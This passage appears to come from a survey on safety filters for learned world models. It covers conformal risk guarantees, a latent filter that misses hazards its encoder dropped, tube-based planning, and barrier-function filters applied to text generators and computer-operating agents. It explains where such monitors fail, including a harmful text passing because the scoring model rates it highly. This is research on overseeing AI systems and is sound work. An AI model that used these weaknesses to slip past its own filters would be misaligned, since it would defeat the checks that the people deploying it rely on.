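This works for any classifier, even a bad one, but the 2% is an average over all dangerous actions. In the experiment, a ball moved through a simulated maze with a block in a random place. A filter that used the latent state of an ordinary world model let through 1.8% of all dangerous actions, but 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block, which its encoder had discarded. The researchers also tested the filter on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter did not distinguish between the two scenes in any pair.

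A classifier that cannot detect the block can meet the 2% limit only by rejecting many harmless actions, 30% in this case. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels reduced this to 16% and let through only 3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. With it, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, compared with 39% for the filter on the ordinary latent state. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped. These results come from one environment. The calibration used random actions, so the 2% limit may not hold for the actions a planner chooses.

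Other conformal guarantees cover different quantities. Seo and colleagues' guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, so it limits false alarms but not missed dangers. Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius that the filter searches. With their settings for the real robot, the theorem guarantees only that, with 75% probability, the error exceeds this radius in at most 55% of the steps in a 170-step run (about 11 seconds). In the experiment, the filter performed much better than this weak guarantee would suggest.

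*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a guarantee for a whole run. Its planner chooses the actions instead of checking another policy's. Around each planned path, it computes a tube that should contain the true latent state at every step, and it keeps the entire tube in the region that a classifier accepts. It divides the allowed risk equally among the steps, so a 95% guarantee over 40 steps allows each step an error probability of 0.125% and requires at least 799 calibration examples.

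In simulation, two robot arms had to move a rope past an obstacle. The planner avoided the obstacle in all 35 runs, while a latent HJ filter avoided it in 37%. The theorem assumes that prediction errors during these runs resemble those in the calibration data. It covers only the latent state, so classifier errors need separate calibration.

### Language models and agents

The same loop can be applied to a program that writes text or operates a computer:

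| | Text generator | Agent that operates a computer |
|---|---|---|
| State | The text so far | The text so far, plus the files and programs the agent can change |
| Action | The next token (a word or part of one) | The next command |
| Failure set | Texts that a classifier rejects | Damage such as lost data |
| Override | A different token, or stopping | A procedure that leaves the computer in a safe condition |

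In *CBF-LLM* (2024), Miyaoka and Inoue apply a CBF to text generation. A second model scores the text, and the filter blocks tokens that would lower the score too quickly. The next state is easy to predict because it is the old text plus one token. If the program may stop at any point, every acceptable text is also a safe state, because stopping keeps it acceptable. The filter's guarantee can therefore be exact for the score, but a harmful text that the second model rates highly will still pass.

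Stopping is not always safe for an agent. If it has deleted the old copy of a database but not finished writing the new one, stopping loses the data. The filter has to intervene before the deletion, which requires predicting what the later commands will do.

People are even harder to predict than computers. Bajcsy and Fisac argue in *Human-AI Safety* (2024) that an AI system's safety depends on the feedback loop between its outputs and people's behaviour. In their approach, the state must include the people involved, the action is the system's output, and failure is harm that may arise only through someone's response. The override is an output that still leaves a way to avoid that harm. They propose a research framework, and a guarantee of this kind would need a justified limit on how people might respond, just as the cart's guarantee needs a limit on the wind.
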